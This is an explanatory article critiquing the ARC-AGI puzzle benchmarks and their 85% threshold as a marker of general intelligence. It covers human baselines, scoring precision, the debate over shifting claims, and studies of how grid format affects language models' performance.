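# Critiques of ARC-AGI and its 85% threshold as a marker of general intelligence

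## What ARC-AGI tests and where the 85% threshold comes from

ARC-AGI (the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence) is a series of puzzle benchmarks used to compare AI systems. The AI researcher François Chollet published the first version in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. Since 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation has run a yearly competition on these puzzles, with a target of 85% correct on a hidden set.

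The benchmark's name can lead people to treat a passing score as a sign of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could learn whatever a person can. Systems have now passed the 85% threshold on two versions. OpenAI's o3 model did so in December 2024 on ARC-AGI-1, the 2019 set, and four competition teams did so on ARC-AGI-2, the harder 2025 set in the same format, in results released in December 2026. (ARC-AGI-3, from 2026, consists of small games and has a separate competition.) How much a pass means depends partly on what the puzzles require and partly on why the threshold is 85%.

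### How a task works

A grid can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns. Each cell holds one of ten values, which people see as colours and programs usually receive as digits. A task gives the solver two or more demonstration pairs, each an input grid with its correct output, and then at least one test input without its output. Here is an invented task, much smaller than most real ones, in which 0 stands for an empty cell:

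```
demonstration 1       demonstration 2       test
0 3 0     0 0 0       4 0 0     0 0 0       2 0 0     ? ? ?
0 0 0  →  0 0 0       0 0 7  →  0 0 0       6 0 0  →  ? ? ?
5 0 0     5 3 0       0 0 0     4 0 7       0 0 8     ? ? ?
```

In both demonstrations the coloured cells drop to the bottom of the grid. In the test grid the 2 and the 6 share a column, and neither demonstration has two coloured cells in one column. A solver who thinks of the cells as solid objects will stack the 2 on top of the 6, giving the rows 0 0 0, 2 0 0 and 6 0 8. Another solver might conclude that each column keeps only its lowest coloured cell, and leave out the 2. Both rules fit the demonstrations. If the task's author had falling objects in mind, the second answer gets no credit even though eight of its nine cells are right, because only an exactly correct grid counts. However, the rules in *ARC Prize 2024*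 (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) allow two attempts at each test input, so a solver could submit both answers.

The idea that one solid thing rests on another is an example of what Chollet calls core knowledge. The term comes from the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke's work and covers ideas that children typically have before the age of four: that objects persist, that things can be counted, that shapes can be symmetrical or connected, and that agents pursue goals. The tasks assume only this knowledge and require no language or facts about the world. Each task follows a different rule, so nobody should be able to prepare for a particular one.

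These restrictions follow from Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* reproduces as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", relative to a system's priors, its experience and the difficulty of the generalisation. Priors are what the system knows about a domain before it starts, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. If two programs begin with the same knowledge and become equally good at a game, one after ten rounds and the other after ten million, the first is far more intelligent by this definition. Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it with enough training data. An ARC task therefore gives the solver very little experience (a median of three demonstration pairs) and assumes only priors that every person shares. ARC Prize similarly defines AGI as a system that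 matches the learning efficiency of humans.

The 85% target does not quite fit this definition, because it measures accuracy and the definition concerns efficiency. ARC Prize accepts that an exhaustive search with unlimited computing power would eventually solve the tasks without showing intelligence, so the target is meaningful partly because the competition limits computing power.

### The test sets

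A score also means little unless the reader knows which tasks it covers. Chollet and colleagues divided ARC-AGI-1 into four sets, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* page lists the same four sets with different sizes.

| Set | Tasks in ARC-AGI-1 | Tasks in ARC-AGI-2 | Who sees them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 400 | 1,000 | Anyone |
| Public evaluation | 400 | 120 | Anyone |
| Semi-private | 100 | 120 | Unpublished, but commercial models receive them through their makers' servers |
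| Private | 100 | 120 | Nobody outside; used only in the offline competition |

The semi-private set exists because ARC Prize cannot test a commercial model without sending it the questions, which carries some risk of leakage. The private set avoids this risk, but in ARC-AGI-1 it still leaked some information through scores. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) report in *ARC-AGI-2* that every competition from 2020 to 2024 used the same 100 private tasks, and that the organisers returned roughly 10,000 scores on them to entrants, each of which revealed a little about the tasks' contents. The public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1 were also generally easier than the private ones. For ARC-AGI-2, the organisers matched the three evaluation sets so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point between them. They also moved the live standings to the semi-private set and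 kept the private set for the final ranking.

### The target in three competitions

Earlier contests, from 2020 to 2023, had raised the best private-set score only from 20% to 33%. ARC Prize 2024 opened on 11 June 2024 and offered a $600,000 grand prize to the first team to reach 85% on the private set of ARC-AGI-1. Entries ran on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, and had to finish all 100 tasks within 12 hours on a single P100 graphics processor without internet access, which came to about $10 of computing per entry. The ban on internet access shut out commercial models, which run on their makers' servers. Winners also had to publish their code. MindsAI reached the highest score, 55.5%, but won nothing because it declined to release its system. The ARChitects took first place with 53.5%, and nobody claimed the grand prize.

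The competition moved to ARC-AGI-2 in 2025, and ARC Prize kept the target at 85%. Scores fell steeply on the harder tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winning team, NVARC, reached 24.03% on the private set at a cost of about $0.20 per task. The grand prize again went unclaimed.

For 2026, ARC Prize kept the ban on internet access and required entrants to open-source their code before they received official private scores. Entrants had more computing power than before. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that ran for twelve hours on four L4 graphics processors and scored 87.22% in the live standings. ARC Prize released the final results on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams scored above 85% on the private set and that the best, Yi-Chia Chen's one-person team Fields Model, reached 91.25%.

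News accounts differ from the competition's rules on what crossing the 85% line earned in 2026. Faisal writes that it "unlocks" the grand prize. Under a pre-launch version of the rules, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, the grand prize would go to the top score, whatever it was, because 2026 was the last year for ARC-AGI-2 on Kaggle, and 85% mattered only for a separate bonus of $200,000. The organisers evidently changed some terms later, since the early rules promised the bonus to the first team to cross 85%, while Faisal reports $150,000 shared among four teams. The reported results are still consistent with the grand prize rule, as EconoTimes, in *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026), names Chen, who had the top score, as the prize's first winner. Because that rule required only the top score, the evidence that anyone passed 85% comes from the private-set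 scores rather than the award of the grand prize.

By then, commercial models had also passed the threshold outside the competition. ARC Prize's *Results* table for November 2026 lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8%.

Chollet and colleagues introduce 85% as the competition's target in their 2024 report and attach the prize money to it, without arguing for 85 over 80 or 90. ARC Prize's page on the second version keeps the figure as a challenge to entrants, again without a derivation, although the tasks had become much harder and the same percentage therefore represented a different level of ability. Chollet and colleagues come closest to a rationale in their 2025 report, where they write that o3, which scored 76% and 88% at two levels of computing power, had surpassed "the nominal human baseline". They give no figure for that baseline in the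 passage, but the remark suggests that they thought ordinary human performance was near the target.

### How people score

Before the first competition, two people whom the organisers knew tried the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1. They scored 97% and 98%, and between them they solved every task. Two acquaintances are not a representative sample, so their scores are weak evidence that 85% is a lenient threshold. Chollet and colleagues later listed the lack of a proper human baseline among the first version's weaknesses.

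For *H-ARC* (2024), researchers at New York University tested a broader sample of people. They recruited 1,729 workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and gave them tasks from the two public sets. The workers averaged 76.2% on the training set and 64.2% on the evaluation set. People usually quote these figures, which allow three attempts per task. With two attempts, as in the competition, the averages drop to 72.6% and 60.2%. Some participants dropped out partway, so the researchers also estimated the average assuming the missing answers had been unusually good. This optimistic estimate is 65.4% for the evaluation set with two attempts. The public tasks were also probably easier than the private ones that the 85% target refers to.

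In the official human testing for ARC-AGI-2, the organisers tested 407 members of the public in person, paying them $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each task solved. Participants solved 62% of the test inputs they attempted. That figure includes many candidate tasks that the organisers later discarded; for the tasks they kept, Chollet and colleagues report 66%, or 75% when counting by task. ARC Prize has elsewhere given the human average as 60%. A forum post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, points out that it is unclear which tasks the 60% covers. It argues for 53% or lower on the semi-private set, because about 4.8 of the nine or ten people who tried the average task solved it. That estimate depends on the number of people who tried each task, which the technical report gives as a range of two to ten, so it could be some way off. None of the published averages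 is close to 85%.

ARC Prize also describes ARC-AGI-2 as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people solved each task. This is compatible with the low averages, and no individual is known to have scored 100%. The same gap appears in the *H-ARC* data for the evaluation set, where 97.8% of the tasks were solved by at least one worker within two attempts, while the average worker solved 60.2%. Some very hard tasks can also pass the two-person rule by luck. If only one person in nine can solve a task and nine people try it, the chance that at least two succeed is still about one in four.

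The *H-ARC* workers' average score on the full evaluation set was 60.2%, so at least 29% of them would score below 85%. If a share *p* of the workers would score 85% or more, the average would be at least 85 × *p*, even if everyone else scored zero. Since the average was 60.2, *p* can be at most 60.2 ÷ 85, or about 71%. The share below 85% must be a good deal larger than 29%, because those workers did not all score zero.

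An 85% score cannot be a necessary condition for general intelligence. ARC Prize itself treats the human mind as the only existing proof that general intelligence is possible, and a large part of humanity would apparently score below 85%.

The human averages understate what patient people can do, because participants had reasons to hurry or give up. In the ARC-AGI-2 sessions, any look at a task longer than five seconds counted as an attempt, and the median attempt lasted 2.3 minutes. Participants had a fixed 90 minutes and earned $5 per solution, which gave them a reason to skip difficult tasks. Allowing for this changes what the 85% threshold means. It would then mark what a person can reach with enough time and motivation, and no one has measured how many people could reach it or how long they would need. Allowing for this also doesn't affect the more modest claim that any general intelligence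 must be able to solve puzzles of this kind at some reasonable rate.

### The precision of a score near the line

The line is also finer than the test can resolve. If one regards the private tasks as a sample of all the tasks that the designers might have written, a score is an estimate of how often the system would succeed on such tasks generally. Its standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the success rate and *n* the number of tasks. For 85% on the 100 private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 that gives √(0.85 × 0.15/100), or about 3.6 percentage points. On the 120 tasks of ARC-AGI-2 it gives about 3.3. The usual 95% margin is roughly twice as wide, so an 85% score on ARC-AGI-2 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 79% to 91%. (The calculation treats each task as a single pass or fail. Some have more than one test input, which alters the figures slightly.)

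A system with a true rate of 82% would have a little under one chance in four of reaching 85% on a given set of 120 tasks, and sampling error could easily explain the difference between scores of 84% and 86%. Chen's 91.25% is stronger evidence of a true rate above 85%. Its standard error is about 2.6 points, so it is about 2.4 standard errors above the threshold, though the best of several thousand entries will usually have benefited from some luck. Sampling error of three or four points cannot account for the rise from 24.03% the year before to 91.25%.

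## What Chollet says a pass shows, and whether the claim has changed

People who argue about what passing ARC-AGI proves often have different claims in mind. They may mean that any AGI would pass (a necessary condition), that only an AGI could pass (a sufficient condition), or just that a pass is evidence of progress. Chollet and the ARC Prize Foundation have mostly said that passing is necessary for AGI and shows progress, but is not sufficient. Their critics suspect that this last point became important to them only once systems began to pass.

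If any AGI would pass, a failure rules AGI out and a pass makes it more likely. By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds that a system is an AGI by 1/*q*, where *q* is the chance that a system short of AGI would pass. If the odds start at 1 to 9, a probability of 10%, and half of these lesser systems would pass, the odds become 2 to 9, or about 18%. If only one in twenty would pass, the odds become 20 to 9, or about 69%. A pass is sufficient to show AGI only if *q* is zero. Guesses about *q* can be badly wrong. Go once seemed to require broad intelligence, but ARC Prize (2025) now lists it among the narrow skills in which AI is superhuman.

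### The record from 2019 to 2026

In his 2019 paper, Chollet wrote that ARC, as he then called it, "can be used to measure a human-like form of general fluid intelligence". Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems rather than apply learned knowledge. He added that the test allowed "fair general intelligence comparisons between AI systems and humans". These are claims about measurement, not claims that a high-scoring program would be an AGI. A reader could still reasonably infer that a program that matched people on ARC would match them in fluid intelligence.

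Mike Knoop, who founded the competition with Chollet, made the most ambitious claims at the prize launch in June 2024. He wrote that a solution would, "at a minimum", open up "a completely new programming paradigm" in which programs generalise "perfectly and reliably". He also wrote that "we" believed a solution to be "on the critical path towards AGI", which means that AGI requires a solution and that finding one would be progress towards it. The "we" presumably included Chollet. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that month, Chollet himself emphasised how easy the tasks were, saying that even children could do them.

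OpenAI announced o3's scores on 20 December 2024. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), a post that the software developer Simon Willison (2024) credits to Chollet, Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough but wrote that "Passing ARC-AGI does not equate to achieving AGI". He did not think o3 was an AGI, because it still failed some very easy tasks.

Seventeen days later Chollet described ARC-AGI-1 more modestly, as "the simplest, most basic assessment of fluid intelligence possible" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He said that failing it meant a near-total inability to handle unfamiliar situations, and that passing it showed "non-zero fluid intelligence" but revealed "rather little" about how intelligent a system was or how close it had come to human intelligence.

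The Foundation's clearest statement of the position came in 2026, before any model had done well on ARC-AGI-3. Lukas Donkers, the first game developer the Foundation hired for that version, was interviewed by the newsletter Push to Talk for *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*. He said that beating the benchmark would not mean AGI had arrived, but that people could be very confident it had not arrived while the benchmark remained unbeaten.

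On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with supporting software suited to OpenAI's models and 62.7% with the Foundation's standard software. OpenAI said "Welcome to the AGI era", as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Foundation's staff called the result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but declined to call Astra an AGI. Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

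Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) states that Chollet brought his AGI forecast forward because progress had been twice as fast as he expected. This seems to be based on remarks by Chollet that a commenter pasted into a Hacker News discussion under a post by the user intenex. Chollet recalls predicting that a leading model would master ARC-AGI-3 in about a year, depending on how directly developers targeted it. It took six months, "about 2x faster than I anticipated". He adds that the speed of progress will surprise many people, but the forecast he revised was about a benchmark, and he gives no date for AGI.

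### The charge of moving the goalposts

A critic can make a good case from this record that the claim has changed. Chollet introduced ARC as a measure of general fluid intelligence that allowed fair comparisons with people. The benchmark was then renamed ARC-AGI, and Knoop promoted a solution as a step towards AGI that would transform programming. Less than three weeks after o3 passed, Chollet described the same test as the most basic one possible. A harder set of puzzles followed, then a set of games, and a fourth version is coming.

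In the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, one user predicted that language models would score well on ARC-AGI-3, that Chollet would accuse companies of gaming it, and that he would then release ARC-AGI-4. The user was right about the scores and the plans for a fourth version but wrong about the reception, since ARC Prize called Astra "a noticeable step-function change" in what leading models can do. intenex concluded, contrary to the Foundation's view, that a system is "effectively AGI" if it masters the best-known test of progress towards AGI after the test's makers have repeatedly made it harder.

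Moving the goalposts means changing the criterion for a conclusion after someone has met it. Setting a new target for a different conclusion does not count, and neither does raising a target that nobody has reached.

The charge fails if the conclusion drawn from a pass is "this system is an AGI". Neither the 2019 paper's claim about measurement nor Knoop's phrase about a critical path set a score that would establish AGI, so o3 had no such criterion to meet. But the evidence that Chollet was already saying before o3 that a pass wouldn't prove AGI is weaker than he suggests. He wrote in ARC Prize's o3 post that the team had repeated this caveat dozens of times that year, but he was recalling this on the day of the pass. Knoop's phrase and Chollet's remark about children do predate o3, and both are consistent with a test that an AGI must pass but a lesser system could also pass.

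The charge has more force when a system's fluid intelligence is being compared with a person's. On the 400 public evaluation tasks, o3 scored 82.8% or 91.5%, depending on how much computing power it used. The workers in *H-ARC* averaged 60.2% on the same tasks, also with two attempts. The tasks had been online for five years, which may have helped o3. Still, o3 did better, and by the 2019 account that comparison should have been informative. By January 2025 Chollet held that a pass revealed little about how close a system was to human intelligence. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* now describes the first two versions as measures of "passive fluid intelligence", which is also narrower than the original claim.

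Chollet may well have been right to lower his estimate of the test. A researcher who learns that a test is easier to pass than expected ought to say so, and a test can be useful for comparing weak systems but of little use for assessing those near the top. But he did lower the significance he gave to a high score after a system had achieved one.

Knoop's promise of a new programming paradigm held up less well. With its larger computing budget, o3 crossed 85% but did not generalise perfectly or reliably. It still failed about 9% of the public tasks, including some that people find straightforward.

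The renaming to ARC-AGI is open to a different complaint, because the new name encouraged people to expect too much of a pass. It was an unhelpful choice if the organisers did not want people to treat a pass as AGI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus alludes to this in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), where he writes that success is not proof of AGI "despite the name of the task". The new name cannot have been a response to o3's pass, because the launch material already used it in June 2024, six months earlier.

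### Why ARC-AGI-2 followed

Chollet wrote in ARC Prize's o3 post that ARC-AGI-2 had been in development since 2022. If so, the decision to replace the first version came well before o3. The designers also addressed an old flaw in the new version by removing every evaluation task that entrants had solved in the original 2020 contest, because such tasks were vulnerable to exhaustive search.

However, part of the final design came after the 2022 start, in response to the kind of system that had just beaten the first version. ARC Prize explains that the designers studied the reasoning models of the day and wrote tasks around their weaknesses. The models could usually find a single rule that applied to a whole grid, but they struggled when several rules interacted, when the context determined which rule applied, or when a shape stood for something beyond its appearance.

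Introducing ARC-AGI-2 still wasn't moving the goalposts in the strict sense, because the Foundation drew a different conclusion from a pass on the new test. It took beating ARC-AGI-1 to show that a system had some fluid intelligence, and said beating ARC-AGI-2 would show that a system was both highly adaptable and efficient.

Competition entrants could have raised a separate complaint. The Foundation replaced the prize tasks when success on them looked close, since a large combination of low-cost entries could already score 81% on the private set. This was not moving the goalposts either, because nobody had yet reached 85% on the original tasks under the competition's rules.

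### ARC-AGI-3 and its scoring rule

The Foundation had started on ARC-AGI-3 by December 2024, before it released ARC-AGI-2, so it cannot have been reacting to high scores on the earlier version. Gregory Kamradt, its president, told Push to Talk that static puzzles cannot test whether a player plans far ahead or keeps updating its beliefs. ARC-AGI-3 therefore consists of 135 small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal.

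The scoring changed as well, from the share of correct answers to a measure based on how many actions the player needs. If *h* is the human baseline for a level and *a* is the number of actions the AI takes to complete it, the level's score is

min(1, (*h*/*a*)²).

eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* gives the example of a person who needs 10 steps and an AI that needs 100, which earns the AI 1%. An AI that took 20 steps would earn 25%, and one that took 8 would earn 100%, since it gets no extra credit for beating the baseline. As Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, an overall score of 100% means completing every level of every game in no more actions than the baseline.

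This rule is closer to Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence than accuracy is, because the number of actions measures how much experience a player needs to learn a game. One critic cited by eWeek argued that the method was designed to produce low scores. Chollet replied that models did well only when people built elaborate software around them. That may be true, but it does not address the complaint about the formula.

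Squaring lowers scores, but it cannot explain how badly models did at first. The best model initially scored 0.50%, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026). Without squaring, it could have scored at most √0.005, or about 7%, because the average of the unsquared ratios cannot exceed the square root of the average of their squares.

The claim that any AGI would pass has a more serious problem. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set each level's baseline at the median number of actions among those who completed it. Up to half of the people who finish a level therefore need more actions than the baseline. A player who needs only 9% more scores about 84% on that level, so an ordinary person could easily finish every game and still score below 85% overall. Donkers's claim holds if "unbeaten" means scores near 1%, as it did when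 he made it, but it would not hold for a model that scored 70%.

With OpenAI's own supporting software, Astra took fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The Foundation had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines, but its staff acknowledged that this was wrong for leading models. Once such a model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

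The Foundation's definition of AGI requires human-level efficiency at learning any skill a human can. By the Foundation's own measure, Astra is that efficient on these games. The Foundation's remaining objection is that the games don't cover "any" skill, because they have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. That is a good reason to deny that passing is sufficient for AGI. The Foundation did not invent this denial for Astra, since Donkers had made it months earlier.

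Donkers, speaking for himself, made a prediction that now looks poor. He expected that only a completely new approach would beat ARC-AGI-3, and that no big laboratory would do it with money and computing power. A big laboratory beat it within six months. It is hard to tell whether Astra uses a new approach because, as Marcus complains, outsiders know little about how it works.

### ARC-AGI-4

The Foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will target the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas rather than known ones. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger similarly describe the benchmark's subject as open-ended innovation.

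Of the three successors, ARC-AGI-4 is the most open to the charge of moving the goalposts. In September the Foundation was still exploring what it should test, and Astra had already mastered ARC-AGI-3. The defence that the Foundation never promised to recognise AGI after ARC-AGI-3 still holds. But the earlier versions could also be defended on the grounds that ordinary people could do the tasks, and that may not be true of a test of invention. Most people rarely produce an idea that is new to the world. If ARC-AGI-4 requires inventions that ordinary people cannot manage, a model's failure will not show that it lacks an ability people have, and the Foundation will have raised its standard from typical human intelligence to something well above it. If the tasks require only the small improvisations that people make every day, the standard will be the same as before.

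### When nobody can write an easy task that AI fails

Chollet has offered a criterion for AGI that does not depend on any particular benchmark. In ARC Prize's o3 post, he wrote that AGI will have arrived when creating tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI "becomes simply impossible". Three months later, ARC Prize adopted this as its way of measuring AGI. The criterion explains why ARC Prize keeps issuing new versions of its benchmark, each an attempt to show that such tasks still exist.

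One objection is that designers who choose tasks because current models fail them will always get low opening scores. Suppose they collect 1,000 puzzles that people find easy, and a model solves 950. If they publish only the 50 failures, the model starts at 0%, just as it would if it had failed all 1,000. A low opening score on tasks chosen this way shows that a gap exists, but not how large it is. Designers may also never run out of such tasks, since any two minds that work differently will probably find different things easy. They could use the same method to collect tasks that are easy for AI and hard for people, and by the same reasoning conclude that humans lack general intelligence.

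Chollet's defenders can reply that the designers could not have selected puzzles that a truly general system fails, because it would fail none. If the model had solved all 1,000 puzzles, there would have been no benchmark to publish. The failures on ARC-AGI-2 also extended beyond the models that the designers had studied. The ARChitects' 2024 competition system, which was not one of the commercial reasoning models, fell from 53.5% on the first version to 3% on the second, while average human scores stayed at roughly 60%. For ARC-AGI-3, Kamradt describes reworking games that human testers could not beat, but he mentions no step at which the team discarded games because models could beat them.

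The reply works best if the criterion is treated as a matter of degree, measured by how much effort it takes to find tasks that models fail and how long models keep failing them. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years. ARC-AGI-3 required eleven game developers and hundreds of testers, and it lasted less than six months before Astra scored 99.9%. This suggests the gap is closing quickly. Part of the speed may come from companies training for the benchmark. Another commenter under intenex's post quotes Chollet warning in February 2026 that scores would "go up fast" if big laboratories targeted ARC-AGI-3 as they had ARC-AGI-2.

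The criterion is much weaker as a yes-or-no test. One counterexample can show that AGI has not arrived, but repeated failure to find one cannot show that it has, because someone might still find one later. Kamradt told Push to Talk that the Foundation makes a "falsifiable claim" that AGI does not exist because people can solve these problems and AI cannot. Astra falsified the premise that AI cannot solve them, but refuting one argument against the existence of AGI does not prove that AGI exists.

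The criterion also depends on what counts as easy for regular people, since many participants failed ARC-AGI-2 tasks that had passed the Foundation's two-person rule. Failing an easy task also does not always show a lack of intelligence. A chess player who had to follow the game as a long string of digits would probably play worse without being any less intelligent, and a model may fail a simple puzzle for a similar reason.

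## Whether the format tests perception and memory instead of reasoning

Some critics think many of language models' early failures on ARC occurred because the models received rows of digits, while people see a coloured picture. A language model processes text as a single sequence of tokens, short pieces of text such as a digit or a word. Turning a grid into a sequence separates cells that touch vertically, so the model may misread the grid. It can then fail a puzzle whose rule it would have found if it had read the grid correctly, which makes its low score poor evidence about its reasoning.

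A small grid illustrates the problem. This one contains a vertical bar of three cells, and the line underneath lists the same 25 cells in reading order:

```
0 0 3 0 0
0 0 3 0 0
0 0 3 0 0
0 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 0

0 0 3 0 0 0 0 3 0 0 0 0 3 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0
```

The 3s are at positions 3, 8 and 13 in the sequence, so each is five places from its vertical neighbour. If the bar were horizontal, they would be side by side. The sequence also puts the last cell of each row next to the first cell of the following row, although they are on opposite edges of the picture. In a grid *w* cells wide, vertical neighbours are *w* places apart. If a separator follows each digit, they are about 2*w* tokens apart, or about 60 tokens in the widest ARC grids.

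The text still contains all the information in the picture, and a reader who knows the grid's width can rebuild the columns by counting. Modern language models can also relate any two tokens in their input, however far apart. So the distance in the text between vertically adjacent cells makes misreading possible, but only experiments can show how often it happens.

### Large grids

Days after OpenAI announced o3, Mikel Bober-Irizar, writing as anokas in *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, sorted the 400 public evaluation tasks by the number of cells in their demonstration grids. Earlier models did well on the smallest tasks but struggled above 512 cells, while o3 handled tasks of up to perhaps 4,096 cells. The success rates of the human workers tested in *H-ARC* did not depend on task size, so it is unlikely that the larger tasks just have harder rules. o3 did better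 than the average worker on small tasks but worse on the largest ones.

anokas then kept the rules the same and changed only the size. Doubling every row and column of a task makes each cell a two-by-two block and leaves the puzzle looking much the same to a person. OpenAI's o1-mini, an earlier and smaller reasoning model, had solved 39 tasks at the first try. It solved only 8 of the enlarged versions.

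Luck in the original run cannot explain much of that drop. Of the 57 tasks o1-mini had already solved once in ARC Prize's testing, it solved 39 again, or 68%. At that rate, it would have solved about 27 of the 39 another time.

The experiment doesn't show whether o1-mini misread the larger grids or made mistakes in writing out its answers. A 30-by-30 answer takes up to 1,800 tokens, and one wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong. A model that copies each cell correctly 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, would get a 225-cell answer entirely right about 80% of the time, but a 900-cell answer only about 41% of the time. anokas saw o3 make such errors, apparently having the right idea but skipping a row or producing a grid of the wrong size.

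Most ARC tasks cluster around 1,024 cells, so a model that learns to handle grids of that size starts solving a large part of the benchmark at once. anokas concludes that ARC may have understated the reasoning of earlier models and overstated o3's improvement when it jumped past 85%.

### Misreading the grid and misapplying the rule

A more direct way to test perception is to ask a model what is in a grid, with no rule to find. Wen, Wang and Bilal (2025), in *How Modality Shapes Perception and Reasoning*, did this with five ARC-AGI-2 tasks, mainly using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They presented each grid in several text and image formats and scored the model's descriptions out of 100, deducting points for missing, misplaced or invented features. Descriptions averaged 86 when the grid was in JSON, which puts brackets around each row and commas between cells. They averaged 78 when the text listed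 the grid column by column, and about 71 when it used unseparated rows.

The mistakes are more informative than the averages, which come from only five grids. When the model read a grid row by row, it placed a green cell one column too far to the right. When it read the same grid column by column, it placed two other cells one row too high. One would expect these errors from a reader who keeps track of the current row or column but loses count of the cells within it.

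Gemini still misread some grids when they were presented as images. Image models divide a picture into square patches, and when several cells fell within one patch, Gemini sometimes described a single cell as a larger block. Wen and colleagues ran one image format twice on the same grid and got scores of 90 and then 50, so small differences between formats mean little. They tested complete solutions on only one task, where the model did best when given both text and an image. A typical answer then had about 69% of its cells right, which would still score zero under ARC's rules because every cell must be correct.

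In *Think Visually, Reason Textually*, Zhang, Zang and colleagues (2025) separated finding a rule from applying it. A model first saw the demonstration pairs as either text or images and wrote down the rule, then applied it using text. In a separate comparison, the model took the rules it had found from images and applied them using either text or images.

| Model | Rule found from text | Rule found from images | Image-derived rule applied with text | Image-derived rule applied with images |
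|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.5% | 13.5% | 13.5% | 6.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 35.25% | 38.75% | 38.75% | 23.75% |
| o4-mini | 42.5% | 45.5% | 45.5% | 25.0% |

Images helped all three models find rules, but only by about 3 points. They lowered accuracy in applying the rules by 7 to 21 points because the models lost track of individual cells. The small gain in finding rules might suggest that misread text was not the main obstacle. But the models also read images badly, so the experiment does not show how much an accurate view of the grid would have helped.

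### When text is the easier format

Models have often done much better with text than with images, although the objection assumes that text puts them at a disadvantage. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, tested models on ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles in the ARC style. With one attempt per puzzle, o3 solved 77.1% from text and 5.6% from images. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed similar gaps. People, who worked from images, solved 73%.

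The image scores also understate how much the models understood. When o3 could run Python code to analyse the images, it solved 29.2% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40.0%. Gemini solved 5.8% and stated the intended rule for 23.5%. In these cases the models often found the rule but failed to produce the grid, much as critics say happens with text.

Models may also benefit from the particular digits that ARC uses. In a preliminary test, Beger and colleagues replaced each digit with a symbol, such as an exclamation mark for 0, which left each puzzle's layout and rule unchanged. GPT-5.2's score on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another. On ARC-AGI-2 it fell by about 6 and 10 points. The researchers think training on ARC tasks had made the model too accustomed to the usual notation. The symbols may also be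 harder to process for some unrelated reason, but either way the standard score overstated how well the model handled the same puzzles in unfamiliar notation.

The choice among sensible text formats matters less. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) compared nine formats and settled on comma-separated digits. Poor choices lowered performance by roughly 10%. Formats that are hard for models to write, such as a bare list of coordinates, did substantially worse.

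### A model built for pictures

Hu, Cy and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, avoided language altogether. They treated each puzzle as a matter of turning one image into another and trained a small vision model, with 18 million parameters, only on ARC-style data. (The model also trained briefly on each new task's demonstration pairs before answering.)

The researchers began with a model that had no built-in sense of two-dimensional space, which scored 26.8% on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1. Encoding each cell's row and column, in two successively better ways, raised the score to 43.0%. Processing small patches of neighbouring cells and training on shifted and resized grids raised it to 54.5%. Resizing alone added 6.2 points. It teaches a model that a puzzle stays the same when its cells get bigger, which o1-mini apparently failed to recognise.

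A combination of several such models reached 60.4%, about the same as the average *H-ARC* worker. This suggests that a good part of the difficulty of ARC-AGI-1, at least for a small model, lies in handling space. The same combination scored only 11.1% on ARC-AGI-2, so its spatial abilities weren't enough for the harder rules, though training only on tasks from the first version may also have lowered its score.

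### What the passes settle

One reply to the format objection is that a general system should cope with an awkward format. anokas accepts that this is reasonable to expect of an AGI, but repeats an analogy heard at a conference, that giving a language model these grids is like asking people to reason in four dimensions. The analogy overstates the difficulty, because nobody can picture four dimensions, but a person given rows of digits could colour them in on squared paper. Nobody seems to have measured how well people would do with the digits alone.

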